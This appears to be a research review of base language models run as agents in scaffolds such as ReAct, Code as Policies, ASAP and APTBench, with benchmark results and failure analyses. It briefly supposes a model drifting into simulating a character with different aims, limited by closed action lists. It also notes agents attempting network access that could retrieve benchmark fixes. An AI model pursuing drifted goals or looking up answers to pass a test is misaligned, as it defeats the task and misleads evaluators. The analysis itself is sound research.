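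Instruction tuning did not give a consistent advantage. Yao ran the same prompts on both models, and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 beat PaLM-540B on ALFWorld, where it scored 78.4%, and on HotpotQA, by about a point. It did worse on FEVER (54% against 62.2%) and WebShop (35.8% against 40%). The two models differ in many ways besides instruction tuning, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

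### How ReAct failed

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with chain of thought on HotpotQA by hand-labelling 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts for each method.

| Cause of a wrong answer | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including repetition | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | does not apply |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, worded differently from the key | 29% | 28% |

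Real observations largely stopped the model from inventing facts. It still had trouble deciding what to do next, especially after an unhelpful search. It also got some answers right by luck. Asked which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time, the agent found a district of Venice and a 2013 film instead of the games. It concluded that San Marco came first, which matched the reference answer. About 6% of ReAct's correct answers rested on mistakes like this, compared with 14% for chain of thought.

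In one frequent reasoning error, the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. Yao and colleagues did not count these cases separately. They suspected that the cause was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Once a cycle has appeared in the context a few times, another round may be the most probable continuation.

A published ALFWorld transcript shows the action-only agent in such a loop. The agent was supposed to put a clean knife on a countertop. It picked up a knife and tried to clean it in the sink without first walking to the sink, and the game returned "Nothing happens." The agent then tried to take a second knife, tried to take the first knife, which it was already holding, and tried the cleaning command again. It repeated these steps until the end of the transcript.

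The loop could be an auto-suggestive delusion like the gambler's. The model may have treated its own command to clean the knife as evidence that the agent was already at the sink, and "Nothing happens" is too vague to correct this mistake. But greedy decoding could produce the same loop without any such inference, so the transcript fits both explanations.

Thoughts also seemed to help more when they tracked progress as well as goals. In another version, the model's thoughts could only break down the current goal and name the current subgoal, and average success fell from 57% to 48%. In the knife game, this agent wrote that it needed to find a clean knife, picked up a dirty one, put it on the countertop and then kept trying to put it there again. The researchers suspected that the phrase "a clean knife" had led the model to treat the knife as already clean. The full ReAct agent noted that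 it had the knife and still had to clean it, and it finished the game.

Because that record is text, a person can edit it. In another failed game, someone deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to a later one, and the agent then succeeded. The edits did not change the network, so this result fits the account in which a simulated character's goals and beliefs depend on the context.

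### Smaller models

ReAct scored lowest of the four prompting methods on HotpotQA when used with the smaller versions of PaLM, which had 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. Even the prompt that asked only for an answer scored higher. Yao and colleagues thought that these models could not learn both reasoning and acting from a handful of examples.

Fine-tuning the small models on 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in correct answers made ReAct the best of the four methods instead of the worst. The fine-tuned 8-billion model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. Fine-tuning on answers or chains of thought helped much less, probably because it taught the models facts rather than how to look them up.

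The small base models could learn to run the loop, so their poor few-shot scores understated what they could do with a little training. However, the training data was weakened by keeping every trajectory with a correct answer, which would have included the lucky San Marco attempt.

### Choosing from a closed list

Small base models could still plan if the scaffold prevented invalid output. In *Few-shot Subgoal Planning with Language Models*, Logeswaran, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested the openly available base models GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Given 22 examples, each model turned a household instruction into a plan such as "slice apple, heat in microwave, put in dining table". Plans could use only seven actions and 80 kinds of object. At every token, the scaffold ruled out any continuation that could not become a valid plan.

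GPT-J's most probable plan matched the reference plan 36.1% of the time. The reference was among its ten most probable plans 71.1% of the time, so the model often gave the right plan a high probability without ranking it first. One reason is that models tend to copy from the prompt. Logeswaran and colleagues corrected for this by scoring each plan h for an instruction τ as

½ log p(h | τ) + ½ log p(τ | h)

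The first term of the new score is the usual one. The second measures how well the plan predicts the instruction, so it is low for a plan that would suit almost any instruction. This score raised GPT-J's first-choice matches to 47.8% and GPT2-XL's from 23.3% to 32.2%.

*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia et al., 2023) left more of the decision to other software. It uses two language models to plan for a robot arm with a fixed set of skills, such as picking up a box or pulling it closer with a hook. The instruction-tuned text-davinci-003 writes complete plans. code-davinci-002, which is probably a base model, translates the instruction into goals that a program can check and proposes single steps when no complete plan works.

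The step-by-step search multiplies two numbers for each proposed skill:

score = (probability from the language model) × (estimated chance of physical success)

Suppose the language model gives "pick up the blue box" a probability of 0.6 and "pick up the hook" 0.3. If the blue box is out of reach, its chance of success might be 0.1, against 0.9 for the hook. Multiplying the two numbers for each skill gives scores of 0.06 and 0.27, so the planner chooses the hook even though the language model gave the box a higher probability. The planner adds this skill to the plan, predicts where the objects will end up and checks whether that state satisfies the goal. The robot moves only after some predicted state does.

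The complete system succeeded in 82% of attempts on six kinds of table-top task, compared with 13% for agents modelled on two earlier designs, SayCan and Inner Monologue. Those agents used the same model, code-davinci-002, and the same skills, but they chose one skill at a time, considering only the current step, and had to decide for themselves when to stop. They often completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals but still failed the task, typically because an early step had made a later one impossible.

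The hardest tasks gave no advance information about which objects the arm could reach, and complete plans from text-davinci-003 almost always failed on them. Step-by-step search with code-davinci-002 alone solved 40% to 60% of these tasks. In a separate comparison over 120 runs, the success rate was about 10% higher when the system checked for a goal fixed at the start than when the language model chose when to stop.

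Lin and colleagues also saw code-davinci-002 cycle through the same skills, which they attributed to a bias toward recent text. The feasibility filter could not prevent this, because a skill can be feasible without being useful.

### Programs that carry the goal

A scaffold can also relieve the model of the loop altogether. In the system that Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, built for robots, code-davinci-002 writes a whole program in response to an instruction. The prompt lists the available functions and gives examples of instructions with matching code. This invented case shows the idea:

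```
# push the cup to the right until it touches the box
while not touching("cup", "box"):
    push("cup", right=0.05)
```

The first line is the instruction, and the model writes the other two. Python then runs them, checking before each push whether the cup has reached the box. The goal cannot change during the task because it is the loop's condition. But the model is not called again, so it cannot respond if the cup falls off the table.

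If the program calls a function that does not exist, the scaffold has the model write it, and repeats this for any further missing functions. Before running any code, the scaffold rejects code that imports other software or calls commands that execute arbitrary text.

Liang and colleagues tested the system on a simulated table with colored blocks and bowls, with 50 trials per task. They compared it with CLIPort, a robot controller trained on 30,000 demonstrations, and with a language model that planned in ordinary sentences and could not handle tasks that need exact positions.

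| Test | Code as Policies | CLIPort | Plans in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar instructions and details, several steps | 97.2% | 78.8% | 86.4% |
| Familiar instructions and details, exact positions | 89.3% | 97.3% | not possible |
| New details, several steps | 97.6% | 36.8% | 88.0% |
| New details, exact positions | 73.3% | 0% | not possible |
| New instructions and details, several steps | 80.0% | 0% | 64.0% |
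| New instructions and details, exact positions | 62.0% | 0.01% | not possible |

The model clearly generalized better than the trained controller, and it did better when it wrote code than when it wrote plans in sentences. The researchers also ran the system on real robots, including one in a kitchen, but gave no success rates for these demonstrations. They said it struggled with commands much longer or more complex than its examples, and that they could not tell in advance whether a program would be correct.

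The approach lasted, and *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) credits Liang and colleagues with giving it a clear form. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) describes the gap between symbolic code and the physical world as still the central bottleneck for code-driven robots.

### Planning again after a failure

Minecraft demands longer plans. To get a diamond, a player has to complete at least 13 subgoals in the right order, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, divided the work as follows:

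1. code-davinci-002 writes a plan, with the materials and tools for each step.
2. A trained network, the selector, picks the step that looks quickest when several could come next.
3. Another trained network, the controller, moves the character and tries to complete the step.
4. If the step fails, a program describes the situation, including what the character is carrying.
5. text-davinci-003 explains the failure, for instance that mining iron requires a stone pickaxe.
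6. code-davinci-002 reads the description and explanation and writes a new plan.

The scaffold matches every step to one of 262 known skills and checks the character's inventory to see whether the step succeeded, so the planner never has to detect a failure itself.

Across 71 tasks with 30 runs each, the system succeeded 48.56% of the time, compared with 39.36% without the selector and 25.77% for a version of Code as Policies with the same planning model and controller. Most of the improvement came from repeated planning, which raised the success rate from 28.6% with only the first plan to 79.8% on basic tasks such as making a wooden door, and from 0.6% to 12.6% on tasks that need iron. The model's context had room for only seven or eight rounds of planning.

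The system obtained a diamond in 0.59% of attempts. With a perfect controller in place of the trained one, the rate was 60%, so the planner could produce a workable plan more often than not. The trained controller often failed at single steps. It cut oak wood within the time limit 39% of the time, and mined a diamond 35% of the time when it had the right pickaxe.

Wang and colleagues also tried the pretrained version of Meta's LLaMA2-70B as the planner on four simple tasks. It succeeded 40% to 60% of the time, compared with 67% to 90% for code-davinci-002. This small test suggests that an ordinary base model could do the planning, though less well. The model also needs text about Minecraft in its pretraining data, and the web has plenty.

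### Trial and error in the prompt

All these agents relied on examples from people. Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*, replaced those examples with the agent's own attempts. Policy iteration is an old method in which an agent estimates how well each action would turn out if it otherwise continued as before, switches to the best action, and repeats. In their version, the model's weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes.

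The model was Codex, though the paper names it as code-davinci-001 in one place and code-davinci-002 in another. It had two jobs. As a world model, it predicted the next state, the reward and whether the game would end, from a prompt with similar moments in past attempts. As a policy, it chose the next action by continuing from recent attempts. Alternating between these jobs, it imagined a complete game for each possible first action a in the current state o. The scaffold then added up the predicted rewards:

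Q(o, a) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Finally, the scaffold took the action with the highest total and saved the real result for future prompts.

In the simplest game, the agent stands on one of eight squares, numbered 0 to 7, and earns 1 point if it tries for the goal on square 4. Suppose it stands on square 3 and the discount factor γ is 0.8. Trying for the goal at once earns 0. Stepping right and then trying earns 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If it first steps left, it needs two steps right to reach square 4, so the total is 0.8³ = 0.512. The scaffold therefore steps right.

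These estimates start low because the imagined later moves are as poor as the agent's recent ones, a problem called predictor-policy incoherence. The estimates rise as better attempts are added to the prompt, much as they would if the model were repeatedly retrained.

Brooks and colleagues tested the method on six tiny games, including a nine-square maze and a game of catching a falling ball. Of the four methods they compared, only theirs found good policies in all six. They plotted the shortfall from the best possible score over four runs per game and gave no success rates. Smaller models, including GPT-J and OPT-30B, learned at most the simplest game.

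Codex had considerable help. The prompts included hints, such as whether the current square was the goal, and the scaffold balanced the examples so that rare events appeared often enough. The scaffold also chose every real action, so Codex had to predict when the reward would come but did not have to pursue it.

### The scaffold's share of the work

The systems differ most in how they kept the agent on its task.

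| System | Left to the language model | Done by the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Subgoals, record of progress, choice of action, when to finish | Kept the task in the prompt and stopped question-answering after five or seven steps |
| Logeswaran and colleagues | Ranking of plans | Allowed only valid plans |
| Code as Policies | One program per instruction | Ran the program and tested its conditions |
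| Text2Motion | Goal in checkable form, suggestions for skills | Removed infeasible skills, checked the goal, ended the plan |
| Describe, Explain, Plan and Select | Plans and explanations | Detected failures, reported them with the task, chose among next steps |
| Policy iteration with Codex | Predictions and imagined moves | Added up rewards and chose every real action |

Some experiments changed the scaffold but kept the same model. With code-davinci-002, replanning nearly tripled success on basic Minecraft tasks. To compare models, Wang and colleagues tested four of them in their Minecraft system. First plans on basic tasks succeeded 20.3% of the time with ChatGPT, the lowest rate, and 49.2% with GPT-4, the highest. With the full scaffold, the range was 70.2% to 89.3%. A good scaffold thus made up for much of the difference between models on easy tasks. On tasks that need iron, GPT-4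 still succeeded about three times as often as ChatGPT, at 16.4% against 5.2%.

These demonstrations are good evidence that pretraining supplies much of what an agent needs to know. PaLM-540B and GPT-J had no training as assistants, but they could turn instructions into sensible steps when given a few examples. The results from code-davinci-002 also support this, though there is some doubt about how it was trained. Text2Motion and the Minecraft agent are weaker evidence about base models because each used an instruction-tuned model for part of the work.

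These systems are much weaker evidence about whether a base model keeps to a goal. In most of them, a model that was poor at keeping to its goal could have scored just as well, because the scaffold restated the goal, checked it or turned it into code. ReAct is the main exception, and the way its agents got stuck repeating steps suggests that they were often poor at keeping to the goal. But the label "reasoning error" covers both agents that lost the goal and agents that still had it but couldn't find the next step.

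The closed lists of actions also limited what an agent could do if its goal changed. The WebShop agent could not spend real money, and the question-answering agent could search Wikipedia but not edit it. If the model had begun to simulate a character with different aims, that character could have done little except fail the task.

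## Tests of current base models on full software and research tasks

In 2025 it was still doubtful whether a base model could work through a full agent task without a scaffold that handled much of it. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) called testing base models on full agent tasks infeasible because the models struggle with complex instructions and with tasks that take many turns, so they gave the models fixed questions instead. In October 2026, eight of those nine researchers ran six base models on full software and research tasks. The best model fixed more than a third of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

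### How the harness works

Qin and colleagues named their method ASAP, for Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation. It treats a base model as a program that continues documents rather than as an unfinished chatbot. The researchers took scaffolds written for tuned models, removed the system prompt and the chat formatting, and left the tasks and tools largely as they were. They did not change the models' weights. An attempt to fix a bug runs as follows:

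1. The prompt contains the first three steps of another attempt at the same bug, made by a tuned model. Each step has a thought, a command and the command's output.
2. The base model continues the loop for at most 30 steps. It writes its thoughts under headings in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and its commands between XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets.
3. If the model submits its work before it has changed any source file, the harness rejects the submission and adds a hint to edit at least one file first. A second empty submission ends the attempt.
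4. If the model keeps issuing the same command, the harness holds the command back and adds a hint to try something else. If the model falls into the same pattern again, the attempt ends.

The harness never writes an edit for the base model. The opening steps come from attempts by three tuned models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7. For each task, the researchers picked one of these attempts at random and gave every base model the same opening steps from it.

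Yao and colleagues suspected that greedy decoding caused ReAct's loops. ASAP samples tokens with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.7, and base models still repeated commands often enough to need the rule about repetition, so greedy decoding cannot be the only cause.

### Results on three benchmarks

In SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives a description of a bug and a copy of the code, and hidden tests check the repair. Qin and colleagues ran it with two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks for an agent at a Linux command line. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 hard research questions, which the agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. Each model made eight attempts at every task, and the table gives Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt.

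| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70% | 37.52% | 25.84% | 29.44% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% | 39.23% | 26.69% | 26.31% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 32.95% | 19.80% | 20.53% |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97% | 19.73% | 16.01% | 23.34% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38% | 4.00% | 13.76% | 17.36% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 7.12% | 4.67% | 12.50% | 14.64% |

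These averages don't show how much results varied by chance between attempts. With SWE-agent, MiMo-V2.5 fixed 297 of the 500 bugs (59.4%) at least once in eight attempts, but only 82 (16.4%) in all eight.

Model size does not predict the results well. Qwen3.5-9B did better than GLM-4.5 on everything except the research questions, although GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, about forty times as many. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B are close in size, and both use about 3 billion parameters per token, but the newer Qwen3.5 model fixed almost five times as many bugs with SWE-agent and almost ten times as many with OpenHands. Differences in training data are a likely reason. When Qin and colleagues trained their own model, the largest gain came when they added agent-trajectory data and longer documents.

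Scores also depend on the scaffold. Qwen3.5-9B gained 11 points when the scaffold changed from SWE-agent to OpenHands, while Qwen3-30B-A3B lost three. The top two of the six models swapped places, as did the bottom two, but the ranking otherwise stayed the same. A comparison of strong and weak base models therefore holds when the scaffold changes, but a gap of a few points between two models may not.

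The best model scored about twice as high as the worst on the research questions, but five to ten times as high on the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The smaller gap on research questions may be because there are fewer ways to go wrong when answering from search results than when editing an unfamiliar code base.

Gemma's low scores were probably due in part to trouble with the format of the loop. *No Second Run* (2026) tested the same base model on ordinary benchmarks and found its results so sensitive to prompting that the evaluation used separate settings for it, whereas ASAP used one configuration for all six models. When Qin and colleagues gave four of the models the same light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples, Gemma's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.12% to 18.70%, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's rose only from 34.23% to 37.47%.

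### What the format contributes

To choose the layout, Qin and colleagues tested four options on 100 randomly chosen bugs, with three attempts at each bug. JSON did worst, plain Markdown and plain XML fell in between, and the combination of headings and tags did best.

| Layout | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33% | 14.67% |
| Markdown | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML | 27.00% | 38.00% |
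| Markdown and XML | 33.00% | 42.00% |

The combined layout lets the model write its thoughts as ordinary prose and asks for exact syntax only around the command.

The gap between the two models also depends on the layout. In JSON, MiMo fixed more than three times as many bugs as Qwen, but in the best layout it fixed only about a quarter more. Testing only in JSON would have made Qwen look nearly useless as an agent.

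### What the borrowed steps contribute

The three opening steps are the most debatable part of the design because they come from the same bug the base model has to fix. The researchers also tested fewer opening steps on the same 100 bugs.

| Opening steps from a tuned model | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.00% | 28.00% |
| One | 27.67% | 32.00% |
| Three | 33.00% | 42.00% |

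The steps could help because they demonstrate the format and because they contain information about the bug. For both models, the second and third steps together added more than the first. Since the first step already shows what a thought, a command and an output look like, this suggests that some of the benefit came from information about the task, although a longer demonstration may also teach the format better. Competent steps may also lead the model to simulate a more competent engineer.

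Qin and colleagues stopped at three steps because some longer openings revealed parts of the official fix. They also replaced the steps with ones from another tuned model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and no score moved by more than three points, so the results depend little on which tuned model wrote the steps. But both sets of steps came from the same bugs that the base models then had to fix, so the check does not show how much of the gain came from information about the bug. Three steps from an unrelated bug would be a better control.

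The effect of the hints is harder to assess because the researchers did not test the harness without them. Some attempts that would have ended with an empty submission must have continued to a real edit, and a few of those may have succeeded. These two models can probably fix about a quarter of such bugs when given only the task and an occasional hint, and up to two fifths when a stronger agent has started the work.

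Even the lower figure is well above what one would expect from the 2025 view of base models. The models had no worked steps to copy in those runs, and they had not been further trained to act as assistants. Their training data very probably included many records of programmers at work, and perhaps of agents too.

### Two ways to fail

Qin and colleagues also compared the two strongest models' failures on the same 100 bugs. Each model made 300 attempts with three opening steps.

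| Result | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug | 99 | 126 |
| Changed the code without fixing the bug | 128 | 73 |
| Left no change | 73 | 101 |

Qwen edits code readily but imprecisely. Of the patches (sets of code changes) it produced, 43.6% were correct. In 44 failed attempts, the patch broke something that had worked before, and in 19 it did not touch the product's code. When the researchers read the failed attempts, they often found that Qwen had edited the wrong layer of the program, implemented only part of the required behavior, or changed far more than it needed to.

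MiMo tends to explore, and in a third of its attempts it never produced a patch. The patches it did produce were correct 63.3% of the time. Its failed patches were smaller than Qwen's, with a median of 11 changed lines compared with 16, and fewer of them broke working code (20 compared with 44). Repetition ended 24 of MiMo's attempts and nine of Qwen's, so it explains at most a quarter of the attempts in which MiMo produced no patch. Most of the others must have run out of steps or ended in an empty submission.

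MiMo fixed 126 of the 300 bugs, and would have fixed 190 if it had produced a patch in every attempt and kept its success rate. It probably could not have kept that rate, because an agent that edits only when it has found a promising place will leave the hardest bugs untouched, which raises its success rate on the rest. Qwen's lower precision may partly come from trying bugs that MiMo would have abandoned, so the difference in precision doesn't by itself show that MiMo is the better programmer.

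Some of Qwen's mistakes could be auto-suggestive delusions, in which the model takes its own edit as evidence that it has found the right place. MiMo's long searches look more like the ReAct agents' loops. But both explanations are guesses, and a lack of skill would explain many of the results in the table.

As with ReAct's reasoning errors, the counts don't show whether the agent lost track of its goal or remembered it but ran out of ideas, because either would result in an empty patch.

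### How much SWE-bench Verified measures

Most of these figures come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that is now much less trusted. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 but stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which raises scores while the other lowers them.

Some tests reject correct repairs. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem requires a program to read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name missing from the description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In other problems, the tests check for behavior related to a different bug.

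The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are close to impossible to pass fairly. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the research group Epoch AI's own runs of the benchmark, labels it flawed and gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty. Such flaws matter most for the strongest tuned models, which had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit. They matter less for a base model that fixes a third of the bugs, because many of the problems it fails are sound.

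The second reason, which is more serious for base models, is that the bugs and their official repairs come from public code that developers widely use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce official repairs or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. Given only one task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash repeated details of the task's description and repair, including line numbers. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

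OpenAI did not test any of the six models in ASAP, so nobody knows how much they remember. Memorization is a clear risk because a base model continues text that resembles its training data, and the prompt here contains a description that may have appeared in that data next to its repair. Memorization could also make MiMo look careful, because a remembered repair is small and correct. It is somewhat reassuring that the same two models lead on the other two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and BrowseComp-Plus, which use different tasks.

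An agent could also look up the fix during the attempt. Epoch AI prevents this in its own runs by blocking network access and deleting any project history later than the bug report. ASAP's agents tried to access the network in only 0.6% of trajectories.

A pass is also a modest achievement by working programmers' standards. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review repairs that the automatic tests had accepted. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. In METR's sample, the official repairs changed about 17 lines on average. The base models' results therefore concern small repairs, judged by tests that are too strict in some cases and more lenient than a maintainer in others.

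### A fixed repair procedure

Few other groups have published tests in which base models work on whole tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* ran davinci-002, a much older model, as an agent in 2025. The closest test of newer models is in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which uses bugs from SWE-bench and a few-shot prompt with three worked examples. The models follow a fixed repair procedure called Agentless rather than choosing their own actions in a loop.

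| Base model | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 30.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 9.4% |

Three of the four scores fall in the same range as those of the better models in ASAP, although the procedures differ too much for a direct comparison. The fourth score belongs to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had a familiar problem. According to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, it did not follow the format of the worked examples on this test, although it stayed within about three points of DeepSeek-V3.1 on the report's other coding tests.

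### Fixed questions from recorded trajectories

*APTBench* tests base models without running them in a tool-use loop. It takes records of tasks that people and agents completed, cuts each record at some point, and prompts the base model for what should come next. Longer answers are turned into multiple-choice questions, and language models wrote many of the wrong options. Short answers, such as a single command, must match the record exactly. Most prompts include three worked examples.

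The 3,727 software questions cover installing research programs and fixing bugs. For installation, the model either picks the correct plan over versions with missing, added or reordered steps, or reads the first few commands and writes the next one. For bug fixing, it reads an unfinished attempt and chooses the next plan, with wrong options taken from later in the same attempt. In other questions, it finds the faulty code or picks the official repair from a set that includes failed ones. Another 2,255 questions concern research. In one type, the model reads the record of a web search and decides whether to search again, open a page or stop. In another, it picks the statements in a report that a given web page supports.

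Among the Qwen3 models, the average score on the software questions rose from 24.3% at 1.7 billion parameters to 38.8% at 4 billion, then barely changed up to 30 billion. The researchers took this to mean that models below a certain size lack the abilities of an agent. Training data also mattered, since Qwen3-4B scored far higher than two other models of about 3 billion parameters.

The questions about finding faulty code hardly measure anything yet. The model chooses among four pieces of code, so guessing would give 25%, and the 14 models scored between 22% and 34%. Kimi K2 scored 34% but picked the official repair 66% of the time. The repairs may be easier to tell apart than the pieces of code. But both kinds of question use SWE-bench Lite, another selection of the same public bugs, so Kimi K2 may also have recognized repairs it had seen in training.

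Two base models appear in both *APTBench* and ASAP, and the comparison is instructive.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *APTBench*, software questions | 41.60% | 40.27% |
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | 7.38% | 15.97% |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | 4.00% | 19.73% |
| *APTBench*, research questions | 45.55% | 58.64% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 17.36% | 23.34% |

The research scores rank the two models in the same order. On software, they score about the same on the fixed questions, but GLM-4.5 fixed two to five times as many bugs in a working loop. Part of this mismatch comes from questions that ask for the next command in a bug fix, on which GLM-4.5 scored exactly 0% and its smaller relative GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. GLM-4.5 wrote such commands to fix bugs in the loop, so it probably scored zero because of the expected answer format. Without these questions, GLM-4.5 would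 lead by 46.0% to 43.3%, still a much smaller gap than in the loop.

### Predicting the finished agent

*APTBench* is mainly meant to help developers choose between base models before paying for post-training. Ordinary benchmarks do this badly. *APTBench* compares six models with almost the same score on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, whose post-trained versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on the new questions matched the post-trained versions' results much more closely. The match improved further when the researchers left out questions with very long prompts, including those about the next step in a bug fix. The excluded questions most resemble an agent's work, but they also test whether a base model can handle a long text, which some of the models could not yet do well.

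Other researchers have measured prediction directly, without asking the model questions. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) scores a base model by how well it predicts the decisive steps in recorded trajectories. Across ten base models, the ranking by this measure had a correlation of up to 0.964 (1 would mean the same order) with the ranking of their finished versions on SWE-bench Verified. Singhal and colleagues also scored decisive steps. Of the measures they tried, this one agreed best with the results after fine-tuning, but not closely enough to guide their choice of training data.

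The two findings are compatible because *Before They Can Solve* ranks models from several developers, while Singhal and colleagues had to choose between versions of one model that ended up only a few points apart. In LoCoDiff, another of their measures, a model has to reconstruct a file from its edit history. One base model got none of the files exactly right before midtraining and 26.8% afterward. Yet after the same fine-tuning, the two versions fixed 60.7% and 64.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. A developer relying on LoCoDiff would have expected a much larger difference.

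*PACE* (2026) predicts agent scores from 100 items taken from ordinary tests. Its predictions for SWE-bench Verified were off by 2.09 points on average, but the correlation between the predicted and real rankings was 0.67. This can happen when many models have similar scores, because small errors can then change their order.

ASAP has been tested as a predictor only on a small scale. When Qin and colleagues lightly fine-tuned four models, their ranking stayed the same, but this was not a difficult test because there were so few models and two were far behind the others.

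### What each kind of test misses

A full attempt depends on many abilities but produces one result, so the score does not show whether a failure came from the layout, the scaffold, the handling of a long prompt or a lack of programming skill. Researchers have to read or classify the trajectories to find the cause, as Qin and colleagues did for Qwen and MiMo. Running full attempts also takes a lot of compute, since eight attempts at each of 500 bugs make 4,000 runs for each model and scaffold. A fixed question needs only one short answer and can isolate a single skill.

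Fixed questions don't test how a model handles its own mistakes. In *APTBench*, every question that continues a trajectory starts from the record of a successful attempt. The model never has to continue after damaging a file or misreading search results, so it could score high and still recover poorly from errors.

Fixed questions also cannot reveal auto-suggestive delusions, because assuming that the earlier steps are well founded helps a model continue a successful record. The assumption does harm only in a tool-use loop, where those steps may be the model's own guesses.

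## What further training adds to a base model

Researchers have tested the same model before and after stages of training, at points from early pretraining to the finished assistant. These tests are more informative than comparisons of base models from different developers. Those models differ in size, data and much else, so comparing them does not show which part of training made one a better agent.

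### One model through five stages of pretraining

Qin and colleagues trained their own 30-billion-parameter model, which let them test it during pretraining. They took nine checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from five stages. Each checkpoint attempted all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified eight times, using the ASAP harness.

Stage 1 used general text. Stage 2 used a better-selected mixture that included question-answer and instruction-response pairs, but no records of agents. In stage 3, the researchers added trajectory-like data and raised the context length, the longest stretch of text the model trains on, from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. They raised the context length again to 128,000 tokens in stage 4 and 256,000 in stage 5.

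During stage 2, the model mostly learned to write in the right format. The share of turns the scaffold could parse rose from 88.81% to 99.41%, and the share of valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%. But at the end of the stage, the model fixed only 10.15% of the bugs.

Success rose to 27.30% in stage 3, although the format had little room left to improve. Loops of repeated commands became much rarer, and the share of attempts that ended in a usable patch rose from 36.33% to 63.88%. The share of usable patches that fixed the bug also rose, from about 28% at the end of stage 2 to about 43% at the end of stage 3. Stages 4 and 5 added little, bringing success to 29.95% and then 30.65%.

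Most of this progress did not show up on ordinary benchmarks. During the last third of stage 3, the model's success on the bugs rose by 4.35 points, while its average on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by 0.09. During the last third of stage 2, its average on the ordinary tests rose more, by 2.31 points, compared with 0.73 on the bugs. General text alone also helped somewhat, since success on the bugs rose by 2.23 points during the last third of stage 1.

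The jump in stage 3 has two possible causes, because that stage introduced both the trajectory data and the longer context. An attempt to fix a bug can easily exceed 8,000 tokens. The stage 2 model could process that much text only with a technique that extends the context beyond its trained length, so some of its failures may have come from using the record of its earlier steps badly. The study cannot separate this effect from what the model learned from the trajectory data.

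### Agent data or longer documents

Singhal and colleagues separated the two causes in a different model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. They midtrained two copies of it, each on 100 billion tokens with a context of 256,000 tokens. Agent trajectories made up about a tenth of the text for one copy and were left out for the other. They then fine-tuned both copies and the original model in the same way.

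| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | SWE-bench Verified, average of six scaffolds | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 48.1% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without agent trajectories | 60.5% | 49.9% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| With agent trajectories | 63.5% | 59.8% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Most of the gain came from the trajectories, and long documents full of real code made little difference by themselves. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of one or two points could be chance, but the ten-point difference across six scaffolds is less likely to be. The trajectories came from more than ten scaffolds, which may have taught the model to cope with unfamiliar formats, but the researchers did not compare them with trajectories from a single scaffold.

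Midtraining also helped the model finish tasks. In a longer run of 500 billion tokens, the share of SWE-bench Pro attempts that failed because the context filled up fell from 4.1% to 0.6%. A larger Nemotron model improved most clearly on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks written from scratch, where its success rate rose from 11.7% to 15.7%, but its scores on SWE-bench Pro and Multilingual fell slightly.

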